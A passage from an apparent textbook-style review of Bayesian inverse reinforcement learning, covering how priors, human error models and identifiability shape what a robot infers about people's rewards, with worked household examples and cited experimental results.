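A posterior can also concentrate on a compromise when the data come from more than one person. Suppose one resident doesn't mind mud (w = 0), another minds it a lot (w = 3), and the robot sees ten walks across the rug and ten around it. If the robot assumes a single reward, it becomes more than 99.9% sure that w = 1, which is wrong for both residents. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) uses a prior that lets the system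 infer how many different rewards there are. With two kinds of simulated expert on a 10 × 10 grid, the method sorted all 20 recordings correctly. With three kinds, it made many mistakes because some of the experts behaved too much alike.

### Maximum entropy and the single best fit

Abbeel and Ng's driving algorithm looked for policies with the same feature totals as the expert, but many different mixtures of policies can have the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the distribution over paths that matches the totals and has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no other preferences. For actions with certain outcomes, this again gives the Boltzmann form:

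P(path | θ) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z(θ)

Here f(path) lists the total of each feature along the path, θ (theta) lists the reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all paths. The algorithm searches for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. At each stage it changes the weights in the direction of the gradient, which is the direction in which the log of that probability rises fastest:

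gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

The observed counts are averages over the recordings, and the expected counts are the averages that the current weights predict. Suppose the owner goes around the rug on three walks and crosses it on a fourth. The observed average is 0.5 rug squares per walk. With w = 1, the model predicts each route half the time, for an average of 1 rug square. The difference is −0.5, so the algorithm lowers the weight on rug squares, which raises the penalty w. It stops at about w = 1.55, where the model predicts that the owner will go around on three walks in four.

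But if every recorded walk goes around, the observed count is 0, while the expected count is above 0 for any finite penalty, so w grows without limit. A prior that makes huge penalties improbable would prevent this. Ziebart and colleagues use a training procedure that also tends to keep the weights small.

The algorithm works backwards from the possible end points to find the probability of each action, then forwards from the start to find how often the person would visit each state. This avoids listing every path, which would take too long in a large problem.

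Using whole paths as the options also gives different probabilities from Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action model. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others, because the person first chooses between two directions. So the action-by-action model can make different predictions from the same preferences, depending on where the roads divide.

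The 2008 algorithm needs an approximation when actions have uncertain outcomes. A later version, *maximum causal entropy*, accounts for people not knowing how chance events will turn out. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

Maximum entropy methods usually have no explicit prior and return only the best-fitting weights. Choi and Kim showed that this is equivalent to taking the most probable reward under a uniform prior, and that the same is true of several other early algorithms. Researchers who train neural networks as reward models also often keep only the best fit. Choi and Kim's own method and the algorithm of Shah and colleagues use a prior but also return a single reward. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling from the posterior, but found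 it noisy and slow.

A single reward is convenient, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is. With the uniform prior, the most probable penalty is w = 3 after one walk around and after ten, but its probability rises from 0.61 to over 0.99.

### Faster approximations to the posterior

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) notes that inverse reinforcement learning in real-world applications such as Google Maps generally produces a single estimate of the reward. Methods that compute a full posterior have mostly worked only on small problems, because sampling becomes much slower as the number of unknowns grows.

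*Variational inference* is an alternative to sampling from the exact posterior. The system picks a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts their centres and widths to approximate the posterior. The adjustment favours distributions that make the data probable and penalizes those that stray far from the prior. A 2021 method called AVRIL applied this to inverse reinforcement learning. It trains one neural network to output a mean and a spread for the reward in each state, and another to output Q-values.

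*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extended AVRIL to learn one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. Each kind of evidence has its own likelihood. A rating, for example, shows only which of several quality bands a path falls into, and the bands can differ in width. The likelihood for stops assumes that the person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes accumulate, and it can give recent mistakes more weight. Combining the sources produced better rewards than any single source, and policies that were more robust to changes in the environment.

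Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL underestimates the uncertainty in the reward because it learns a distribution over the reward but only a single estimate of the Q-values. Baur and colleagues also learn a single estimate of the Q-values, so their method may have the same weakness.

The method that Bajgar and colleagues propose, QVIRL, puts the probability distribution on the Q-values and derives the rewards from them:

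R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q* in the next state)

Computing a reward from Q-values takes only a subtraction, whereas computing Q-values from a reward requires planning. In the rug example with w = 0 and no discounting, the best total is −4 from the front door and −3 from the next square along the direct route, so the step between them has a reward of −1. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already used this shortcut to speed up sampling, and QVIRL combines it with variational inference. QVIRL also tracks how the Q-values in different states vary together, which matters because a high value in one state implies high values in the states that lead to it.

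The researchers tested QVIRL on 100 random 8 × 8 grids, with five short demonstrations on each, and used their slower sampling method as the standard for comparison. A 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it in 90% of states and AVRIL's in 52%. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100, policies based on the average reward scored 75 with sampling, 71 with QVIRL and −22 with AVRIL. QVIRL's approximation was less accurate at the extremes of the posterior, and it fell further behind sampling when the researchers asked for cautious policies that do well in the worst 10% of cases.

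QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels, which no earlier Bayesian method had done. After 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a leading imitation method that keeps a single estimate, scored 20.0 and 740. Simulated experts that were Boltzmann-rational by design gave the demonstrations for both the grids and the Atari games, so QVIRL started with the correct human model.

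## Where does the prior come from, and how much does it decide?

Before the robot had watched anybody, the designer in the rug example chose a list of candidate penalties (w = 0, 1 or 3) and how to spread probability over that list, either evenly or with 80% on w = 0. Both choices are called the "prior", although data can correct only the second. Three walks around the rug made w = 3 the most probable penalty under either spread, but no number of walks could have added w = 2 to the list.

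### Rewards that are not on the list

Under Bayes' rule, a candidate reward with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the data. Designers usually exclude rewards without noticing, through their choice of features or the form of the function, rather than by writing down a zero. A weighted sum of features cannot depend on anything outside the features, and it cannot express "mud matters only when guests are coming" unless that combination is itself a feature. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) points out that handcrafted features effectively encode a strong prior about what is relevant to a task. A neural network that computes the reward directly from camera images excludes far fewer rewards, so many more fit a handful of demonstrations, including some that depend on accidental details of the recordings.

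When the true reward is not among the candidates, more data usually push the posterior towards the candidate whose predictions best match the person's behaviour, meaning the one that gives that behaviour the highest average log-probability. Suppose the owner's real penalty is 2. With β = 1, the owner goes around the rug on about 88% of trips, whereas w = 1 predicts 50% and w = 3 predicts 98%. After 100 trips, a robot that started with the uniform prior is almost certain that w = 3.

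That mistake is harmless in this house, because both penalties favour going around the rug. Leaving a feature out of every candidate can do more damage. Suppose the owner doesn't care about mud, and goes around because the cat sleeps on the rug. No candidate includes the cat, so after ten trips the robot gives a probability above 0.99 to the closest one, a heavy penalty for mud. If the cat later moves to the hall, the robot will avoid the empty rug and may run into the cat.

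An experiment in *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) shows how much better it is to treat a feature as probably irrelevant than to rule it out. A robot arm delivers a mug of coffee near a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. A language model reads an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marks the numbers that matter. One version of the method sets the others to zero, so the reward cannot depend on them. The other version keeps them but adds a penalty during training whenever changing one of them changes the reward, and enough data can outweigh that penalty.

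With correct marks, both versions beat an older method that used the instruction only as an extra input. The language model's marks contained errors, and the first version did badly with them, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Hwang and colleagues think this is because the first version could not learn from numbers that the model had wrongly excluded. The second version stayed reliable and matched the older method with up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations.

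### How quickly data outweigh the prior

If two candidates both start with probability above zero, the data multiply the odds between them by the ratio of their likelihoods. A walk around the rug has probability 0.982 if w = 3 and 0.5 if w = 1, so each such walk roughly doubles the odds in favour of w = 3. A designer who at first thought w = 3 a thousand times less likely than w = 1 would favour it after eleven walks around the rug in a row, and one who thought it a million times less likely would favour it after 21.

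*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) proves a similar result about computer programs. The system tries to identify a program the user has in mind by asking what that program would output for chosen inputs. It stops when one group of equivalent programs has more than half the probability. If every answer is certain to eliminate at least half of the remaining probability, a program with a prior probability of one in a thousand takes at most 9 questions to identify, and one with a prior probability of one in a million takes at most 19. The proof assumes that the program's prior probability is above zero and that every answer is correct, but human choices are not always correct.

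Chan and Cotterell also show that the system returns the wrong program only if some wrong group had a higher prior probability than the right one and agrees with every answer the user gave. So when candidates fit the data equally well, the prior determines which one the system returns.

For some differences between rewards, the prior decides no matter how much data there is. Suppose the house also has a wool mat, in a room that none of the recorded trips go near. Candidate rewards that differ only in their penalty for the mat give every recording the same likelihood, so the recordings never change their relative odds. If the prior treats the mat and the rug as unrelated and gives a 70% chance that the mat doesn't matter, that chance is still 70% after a million such trips. When somebody sends the robot into that room, its route depends on the designer's guess about the mat.

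Katupilla and Lakshminath ran into this problem by accident. One of their simulated experts liked blue objects and disliked red ones, but the randomly generated grid contained no blue objects. The recordings therefore showed that the expert avoided red, but not whether it liked blue.

A prior can also link the two penalties. If a designer believes that people who mind mud on a rug usually mind it on a mat, the prior might be set so that each detour around the rug raises the probability of a penalty for the mat. This lets the robot behave sensibly in rooms it has no recordings of. But the strength of the link is another guess, and testing it requires evidence from other people or other tasks, because recordings of this one owner near the rug can't test it.

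### Conventional priors

Many designers use a standard distribution. The uniform prior is the most common choice for expressing no opinion, but a distribution that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. Suppose a designer is sure only that the mud penalty lies between 0.05 and 5, and that going around the mud is the better route if the penalty is above 1. Spreading probability evenly over the range gives an 81% chance that the penalty is above 1. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the penalty, so that 0.05 to 0.5 is as likely as 0.5 to 5, gives a 35% chance. Two designers who each meant to assume nothing could therefore build robots that take different routes on the first day.

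A Gaussian prior, or bell curve, is usually centred on zero. It allows any weight but makes large ones very improbable. A Beta distribution keeps each reward between 0 and 1. Constantin Rothkopf and Christos Dimitrakakis used one for every state in their early work. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), they switched to a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a fixed total reward among the states and so also fixes the scale of the rewards. *VRM* (2026), a reward model for language models' answers, also uses a Dirichlet prior, but for how much each of several objectives counts in judging the answers to a particular prompt.

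Mathematical convenience explains much of the appeal of these shapes. None of them contains any information about what people tend to want.

### Priors from other people and other tasks

A company with robots in 500 homes could do better with Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's *hierarchical* prior, which assumes that each household has its own reward, drawn from a common but unknown distribution. The designer puts a prior on that distribution. Recordings from every household improve the estimate of the common distribution, which serves as the prior for each household. For a new owner, the robot's estimate starts at the average opinion about mud and shifts toward the owner's own as the robot collects recordings.

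Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested this on 20 random tasks with different rewards. A model that assumed one reward for all the tasks slowly got worse, while the hierarchical model did better than both the demonstrators and a simpler Bayesian model, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations. However, they had generated the tasks from a hierarchical distribution, so the prior already had the right form.

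They also thought it awkward to assume a formula for how people make mistakes, and proposed asking the designer how close to optimal the demonstrator probably is, which is easier to answer. The method first estimates the demonstrator's policy from the recordings, then calculates how much that policy would lose under each candidate reward compared with the best policy for that reward. A candidate gets more weight if the designer considers a loss of that size likely. This replaces the Boltzmann formula with a second prior, on the demonstrator's skill.

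Xu and colleagues applied the idea of a shared prior to neural networks. Their method, MandRIL, uses many training tasks to learn a good starting point for the network's parameters. For each task, it adjusts the parameters slightly to fit a few demonstrations, measures how well the resulting reward predicts other demonstrations of the same task, and moves the starting point to improve that score. Training on a new task takes only a few steps from this point, so it can reach only nearby rewards. In simple models, limiting the steps in this way is equivalent to using a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point, but Xu and colleagues call the equivalence a coarse approximation for deep networks.

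The MandRIL experiments used simulated houses, where an agent had to find an object or carry it to another room. After training on 1,004 tasks, MandRIL received five demonstrations of each new task. In houses used in training, it succeeded on 77.3% of new tasks, compared with 65.4% for a network that started from random parameters. In houses not used in training, the figures were 82.6% and 76.5%.

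Ordinary pre-training, which fits a single reward to the same earlier tasks on average, reached only 60.8% in the familiar houses. That is worse than starting from scratch, so experience of related tasks can produce a harmful prior. In a simpler navigation game, MandRIL was far ahead with a few demonstrations, but the network with random parameters had caught up with about 20, which was enough data to make up for its lack of a learned prior.

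Katupilla and Lakshminath's prior for an unknown number of rewards is a *Dirichlet process*, which sorts recordings into groups that share a reward. A recording joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size times how well the group's reward explains the recording. It starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant, α, times how well a newly drawn reward explains it, so a larger α means more groups.

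The designer no longer picks the number of groups but still has to pick α, which can affect the result. With two true groups and 300 rounds of sampling, values of α from 1 to 5 gave three groups, and values of 7 and 10 gave four. At α = 5, the method found the correct two groups after 500 rounds.

The sampling is slow, so Katupilla and Lakshminath also divided the recordings among several processors. Eight processors ran 4.79 times as fast as one, but the accuracy of the grouping dropped from 0.80 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Each processor slightly adjusted its own copy of the rewards, and the program then treated the differing copies as separate groups. The rewards stayed about as accurate as before. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest letting a single processor adjust the rewards, which should remove the problem.

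### Language models as a source of candidates

Collecting demonstrations of a thousand related tasks is expensive, whereas language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about what people care about. By 2023, researchers were prompting language models to write reward functions directly, and newer methods combine the models' proposals with demonstrations or comparisons.

In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the reward as a Python program. The model is given recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random, but no description of the task, and writes several programs meant to score the expert's states higher. An evolutionary search then improves them. The system picks one of the better programs, gives the model its code and some states the program scored wrongly, and asks for a corrected version. The best programs are kept for the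 next round. In some experiments, the system also trains an agent on the best reward so far and adds the agent's behaviour to the bad examples, which exposes loopholes in the reward.

In BabyAI, a set of small grid puzzles with instructions, eight expert recordings per task were enough for GRACE to produce rewards that perfectly separated expert states from the others. Sapora and colleagues trained agents on these rewards and compared them with agents trained with GAIL, an established imitation method that received 2,000 recordings per task. On a test covering many tasks at once, agents succeeded 92% of the time with GRACE's reward, 31% with GAIL and 95% with the true reward.

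In the MuJoCo physics simulator, a four-legged robot trained with GRACE's reward scored 6,085 on average, compared with 5,521 for GAIL with 200 recordings and 6,239 for the true reward. On a humanoid robot, GAIL scored 6,521 and GRACE scored 5,921. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reading the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. GRACE also separated good from bad examples perfectly in recordings of people using the Clock app on Android phones. This test was easier because the bad examples came from other apps, so a reward could pass by recognising the Clock app.

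GRACE uses the language model to choose which reward programs the search considers, but not to weight them by plausibility. Any program the model never writes has, in effect, a probability of zero. The search ranks the others by how well they fit the recordings and returns only the top one.

Another way to divide the work is to have a language model choose the reward's features and use preferences to set their weights. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), two language models talk, one as a stakeholder and one as a facilitator, until they agree on a few measurable features. The system then generates hypothetical pairs of outcomes described by those features and collects preferences about which is better.

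In one test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learned rewards for choosing insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, where the true reward put health risks first. They scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of outcomes matched the true reward's ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. A reward written entirely by a language model from a realistic description of the aims scored 0.27. Their method scored 0.85 when a language model given the same description only answered the comparisons.

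This fits Abbeel and Ng's experience with driving, where people could list the features but not weigh them. The pattern did not hold on one motorway task, where the comparisons gave a score close to zero and the directly written reward scored 0.27. No people took part, since every comparison was answered using either the true reward or a language model.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use a language model for a smaller part of the prior. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may keep it well away from the laptop but forget to watch its distance from people. Their system sorts the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those that are irrelevant. The prior keeps what the demonstrations suggested for well-taught features, is flat for neglected ones, and is a narrow bell curve around zero for irrelevant ones. The more confident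 the language model is that a feature is irrelevant, the narrower the curve.

The robot then asks the person to compare pairs of movements. After five comparisons in simulation, this prior gave results 13.0% better on average than a standard method that combined the same demonstrations with a uniform prior. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four comparisons in one setting.

Discarding part of what the demonstrations imply breaks strict Bayesian practice, but it helps here because the human model wrongly assumed that the person attended to every feature equally. When the system misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, though, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage until the comparisons made up for it. A study with 12 people also found a clear benefit, but the researchers supplied the correct classification of features.

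### Is a language model's prior learned?

A language model's prior is learned, not specified by hand as a Gaussian is, though people still influence it through the prompt and the description of the scene. MandRIL's prior is also learned, but Xu and colleagues trained that starting point on demonstrations and judged it by how well it predicted new ones. A language model is trained mainly on text, and nothing in that training ensures that rewards to which it assigns a 10% probability are right 10% of the time.

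This matters most for methods that calculate with the language model's probabilities. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) has a language model generate hypotheses about what someone wants, a prior over those hypotheses, and the likelihood of each action under each one. If the model is wrong about the person, the same error can affect all three, and then the likelihoods will not correct the prior. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) also allows open-ended hypotheses, written as Python programs that can express subgoals and the order of steps. But it calculates the likelihoods with a planner, which makes the evidence from the data more independent of the prior.

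Chan and Cotterell measured the prior's effect for ordinary programs. Their method samples programs from a language model, weights them by the model's probabilities and asks the questions that best distinguish them. It was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model alone. Errors in the model's probabilities limited the method's accuracy, as Chan and Cotterell's theorem would suggest, since the method can choose a wrong program only if the prior favours it.

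A language model may also do well on a benchmark because its training data included descriptions of it. Sapora and colleagues wrote three new BabyAI levels to guard against this. On one of them, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. On another, agents trained on either reward succeeded only 9% of the time, which makes it hard to judge GRACE's reward. These results are not enough to show that GRACE depends on familiar tasks.

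Chan and Cotterell could check their model's probabilities because they knew the correct program for every test. Checking a prior over human rewards in the same way would require reliable records of what many people wanted, and a designer with those records could learn a prior from them directly.

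## What do the data leave open even when people choose well?

Even if the human model is exactly right and the robot can record an unlimited number of the owner's trips, several rewards may still fit all the data. A reward is *identifiable* if enough data would single it out, up to differences that do not matter. Whether a difference matters depends largely on where the robot will use the reward.

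The most extreme possibility the data leave open is a reward of zero everywhere. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. In an environment with finitely many states, linear inequalities define this set. They require the person's action in every state to lead to at least as much expected reward as any other action. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, because every action then leads to an expected reward of zero. So if we assume only that people act optimally, no recording of a person's behavior can rule out that they don't care about anything.

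The Boltzmann model does not have this particular problem. Under that model, an owner with a reward of zero would take every route equally often, so repeatedly going around the rug is strong evidence against a zero reward.

### Differences that do not matter

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses the term *representational unidentifiability* for ambiguity that no experiment could remove. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes only the units. Adding the same constant to every state's reward gives the agent the same extra reward whatever it does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also count the zero reward as a case of representational unidentifiability.

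Adding a constant to the reward for every step is sure to leave the best behavior unchanged only if the task goes on forever. A parcel trip ends when the robot reaches the kitchen, and each step has a reward of −1. Adding 2 would make the reward for each step +1, so the robot would collect the most reward by never arriving.

A less obvious change is *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ (capital phi) that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, with zero for states where the task ends. The new reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

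r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For behaviour that starts in state s₀ and goes on to s₁, s₂ and so on, this adds the following to the discounted total:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the robot starts and not on what it does. Every policy's total changes by this same amount, so the best policy does not change.

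Take γ = 0.9, and let Φ be −5 on the two rug squares and 0 elsewhere. Stepping onto the rug now lowers the reward by 4.5, moving to the second rug square raises it by 0.5, and stepping off raises it by 5. On the direct route these are the second, third and fourth steps, so the discounted sum is −4.05 + 0.405 + 3.645 = 0. The later increases cancel the whole penalty, so someone who saw only the −4.5 in a learned reward might wrongly conclude that the robot will avoid the rug.

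Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping and positive linear changes to the reward always preserve the best policy. They also proved that any other change can produce a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### A door that was locked in training

Now suppose a door in the hall leads to the kitchen through the nursery, where the baby sleeps. The nursery route takes three steps and the corridor takes six. While the robot is recording, the door is locked and the owner always uses the corridor.

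One candidate reward, again without discounting, gives −1 for each step and nothing else. A second adds a further −10 for entering the nursery. Nobody can enter the nursery, so the recordings never change the relative odds of the two candidates, as with the wool mat.

Then somebody unlocks the door. Under the first candidate, the nursery route is worth −3 and the corridor −6, so the robot should go through the nursery. Under the second, the nursery route is worth −13, so the robot should stay out. If it acts on the first candidate and the second is true, it wakes the baby and its regret is 7 on every delivery. The opposite mistake has a regret of only 3. A robot that maximizes its average reward uses the nursery if the second candidate's probability is below 0.3. Here, that probability comes entirely from the prior.

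One more recording, made with the door open, would nearly settle the question. With β = 1, an owner who doesn't mind entering the nursery would still take the corridor about 5% of the time, while one who does mind would take it over 99.9% of the time. If the two candidates start out equally likely, seeing the owner take the corridor once raises the probability of the second candidate to 0.95.

Economists have the same difficulty. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe identification as a problem that the two fields share. Economists often infer preferences to predict how people would respond to a government policy with no close precedent, which is much like asking what the owner would do if the door were open.

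Two rewards that predict the same choices can also start to predict different ones when the chance of an outcome changes. Suppose that reaching past a vase knocks it over one time in ten, and that the true reward is −10 if it falls and 0 if it doesn't, which averages −1. A reward of +8 if the vase falls and −2 if it doesn't also averages −1, so it predicts the same choices. If somebody then moves the vase to a wobbly stand, where it falls half the time, the true reward averages −5 but the other averages +3, so a robot with the second reward would go out of its way to reach past the vase.

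Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). If an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in training and in use, then for any average value you choose, some reward fits the person's behaviour in training perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof needs rewards that can depend on an action's outcome. A designer could exclude such rewards by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action, but in the vase example this would exclude the true reward too. The robot would learn that reaching past the vase lowers the reward by 1, and would use that figure no matter how wobbly the stand was.

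### What each kind of data can settle

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward function can't be detected from various kinds of data, even with an unlimited amount. The table gives some of their results for a single environment. "Noisy" means that the person's mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, with a known β.

| Unlimited data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best, including scaling and shaping |
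| Noisy behaviour in every state | Shaping, and how an action's average reward is split among its outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of behaviour | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and rewards for anything out of reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any two fragments of behaviour | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The scale, rewards for impossible events and, in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
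| The exact total reward of each complete course | Shaping with zero potential at every starting point, and rewards for anything out of reach |

Comparisons reveal more about the values of people who make mistakes than of people who never do. With β = 1, someone who picks the better of two routes 73% of the time values it 1 more than the other, and someone who picks it 95% of the time values it 3 more. Someone who never errs picks the better route every time, however large or small the gap, so their choices show only which route they prefer.

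The size of the differences in reward matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a parcel that arrives on time is worth 10 and a smashed one 0, and the robot can either deliver late for certain or take a short cut that has a 30% chance of smashing the parcel. The short cut is worth 7 on average, so the robot needs to know whether a late delivery is worth more than 7, not just that it ranks between the other two outcomes. But the advantage of noisy comparisons depends on people's mistakes following the formula exactly. Skalse and colleagues note that many other patterns of error would not reveal the size of these differences.

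Which kind of feedback narrows down the reward the most also depends on how much feedback there is. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* compares four kinds of error-free feedback in a small grid. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most, much as Jeon and colleagues had found. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did, because they can rank any two routes, including two bad ones or two that start in different places.

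A robot that takes a handwritten reward literally has no uncertainty about what to optimize, but it also inherits the reward's mistakes. If the robot treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, as Jeon and colleagues proposed, it learns nothing about the nursery from a designer who pictured the house only with the nursery locked.

If the environment stays the same, most of these kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons are the exception in the table, because they can be insufficient when outcomes are uncertain. Combining two kinds of data helps if each settles something the other leaves open, but Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar things open in any one environment. They suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

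### Watching people in several environments

Amin and Singh use the term *experimental unidentifiability* for ambiguity that a new environment could remove. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at another square, y, which the agent passes through when it lies on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. In another, the agent chooses y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

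An experimenter with complete control over the environment can provably find the whole reward, apart from its units and a constant, with few experiments. The experimenter first pairs up the states and has the agent choose one from each pair, which halves the list of candidates each round until only the best state is left. The worst is found in the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, and these odds give the state's reward. Each experiment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and an error of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 21 environments would be enough.

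Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic. Nobody can rebuild a house so that one step leads to a random room, for example. They therefore also simulated an experimenter who could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With the best single maze they tried, the estimate for at least one square was typically off by more than 5. After 25 randomly generated mazes, the largest error for any square was about 0.97. When the algorithm chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as it could, that error fell to 0.27.

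*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching* extends this to several kinds of feedback. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with the same weights in every environment. If every rug in a house is red, no amount of feedback there can show whether the owner dislikes walking on rugs or on red things, but feedback in a house with a blue rug could. The method, HSCOT, first picks a small set of environments that together expose all the available trade-offs between features, then the feedback to give in each.

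The researchers tested HSCOT on two families of 50 small grid worlds, one of them with lava to avoid, and held back ten layouts from each family to test the learned reward. HSCOT's rewards led to no regret on the unseen plain layouts with any of the four kinds of feedback, and regret was close to zero in the lava worlds. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback left substantial regret in the plain grids and some in the lava worlds. With demonstrations, HSCOT needed an average of only 4.3 plain layouts and 5.5 lava layouts.

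These results come from a simulated teacher who never makes mistakes and already knows the true reward. They show that a few well-chosen environments can be enough, but an owner who can't assign a numerical reward to mud would have to find those environments some other way.

### Working with the rewards that remain

A system can keep every reward that fits the data, known as the *feasible reward set*, instead of picking one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build such a set from the behaviour of several people who want the same thing but are not very good at getting it. Their method takes a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best, and keeps only the rewards consistent with all of these limits.

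In the undiscounted rug example, crossing is worth −4 − 2w and going around is worth −6. Suppose two residents share the same penalty w, and each takes a route worth at most 1 less than the best one. One crosses the rug, so w is at most 1.5, and the other goes around, so w is at least 0.5. Either choice alone bounds w on only one side, but together they place it between 0.5 and 1.5.

Data from another person can shrink the set of possible rewards but not enlarge it. Kim and colleagues proved that the set can shrink towards the rewards that make the best policy optimal even if nobody acts close to optimally, provided that different people's behaviour rules out different wrong rewards. But a constant reward always remains in the set. To avoid choosing it, the method picks the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a baseline policy, known to be worse, by the most.

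One experiment used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden short cuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the truly best policy's shortfall under the learned reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043, where 0 is ideal. With maximum entropy inference, the shortfall hardly changed, going from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, and only one of the 20 demonstrators used any given short cut.

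Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model to judge solutions to arithmetic problems, using demonstrators who could each operate only one of five tools. With demonstrators for all five tools, the model preferred the correct solution to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing. Both experiments depend on the stated limits being right. If a limit is too strict, the set of possible rewards can exclude the true one, and if it is too loose, the data rule out very little.

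Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, take the average of the feasible set, which they call its centroid. This average depends on how the rewards are weighted. They show that the usual choice, a uniform prior between −1 and 1 for every action in every state, gives some policies more weight than others before any demonstrations are observed, because those policies are optimal for a larger share of the rewards. They construct a prior that gives every policy equal weight in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

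With this prior, the centroid has a simple formula that requires no sampling. For an expert who acts optimally, it is 1 for each action the expert took and 0 for every other action in the states the expert visited. In states the expert never visited, the algorithm gives all actions the same small reward. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, an action's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of the expert's most common action in that state. In the original environment, the resulting policy is also optimal under the true reward.

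In a new environment, a robot with this reward tries to repeat the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli saw this in simulated grids where they had reversed the direction controls. When somebody unlocks the nursery, the robot will keep using the corridor, because every step the owner took there still scores 1. That protects the baby, but the robot would also ignore a harmless short cut. Much of the case for inferring a reward was that it should transfer better than copied behaviour. A system that has only the demonstrations, and weights the rewards that fit them in this even-handed way, does something close to copying.

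### Small errors and large regret

With limited data, the estimate of even an identifiable reward will be slightly wrong. Lazzati and Metelli show that if the error is at most ε for every action in every state, the best achievable total reward changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). By the same reasoning, the regret is at most twice that. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the regret is at most 2.

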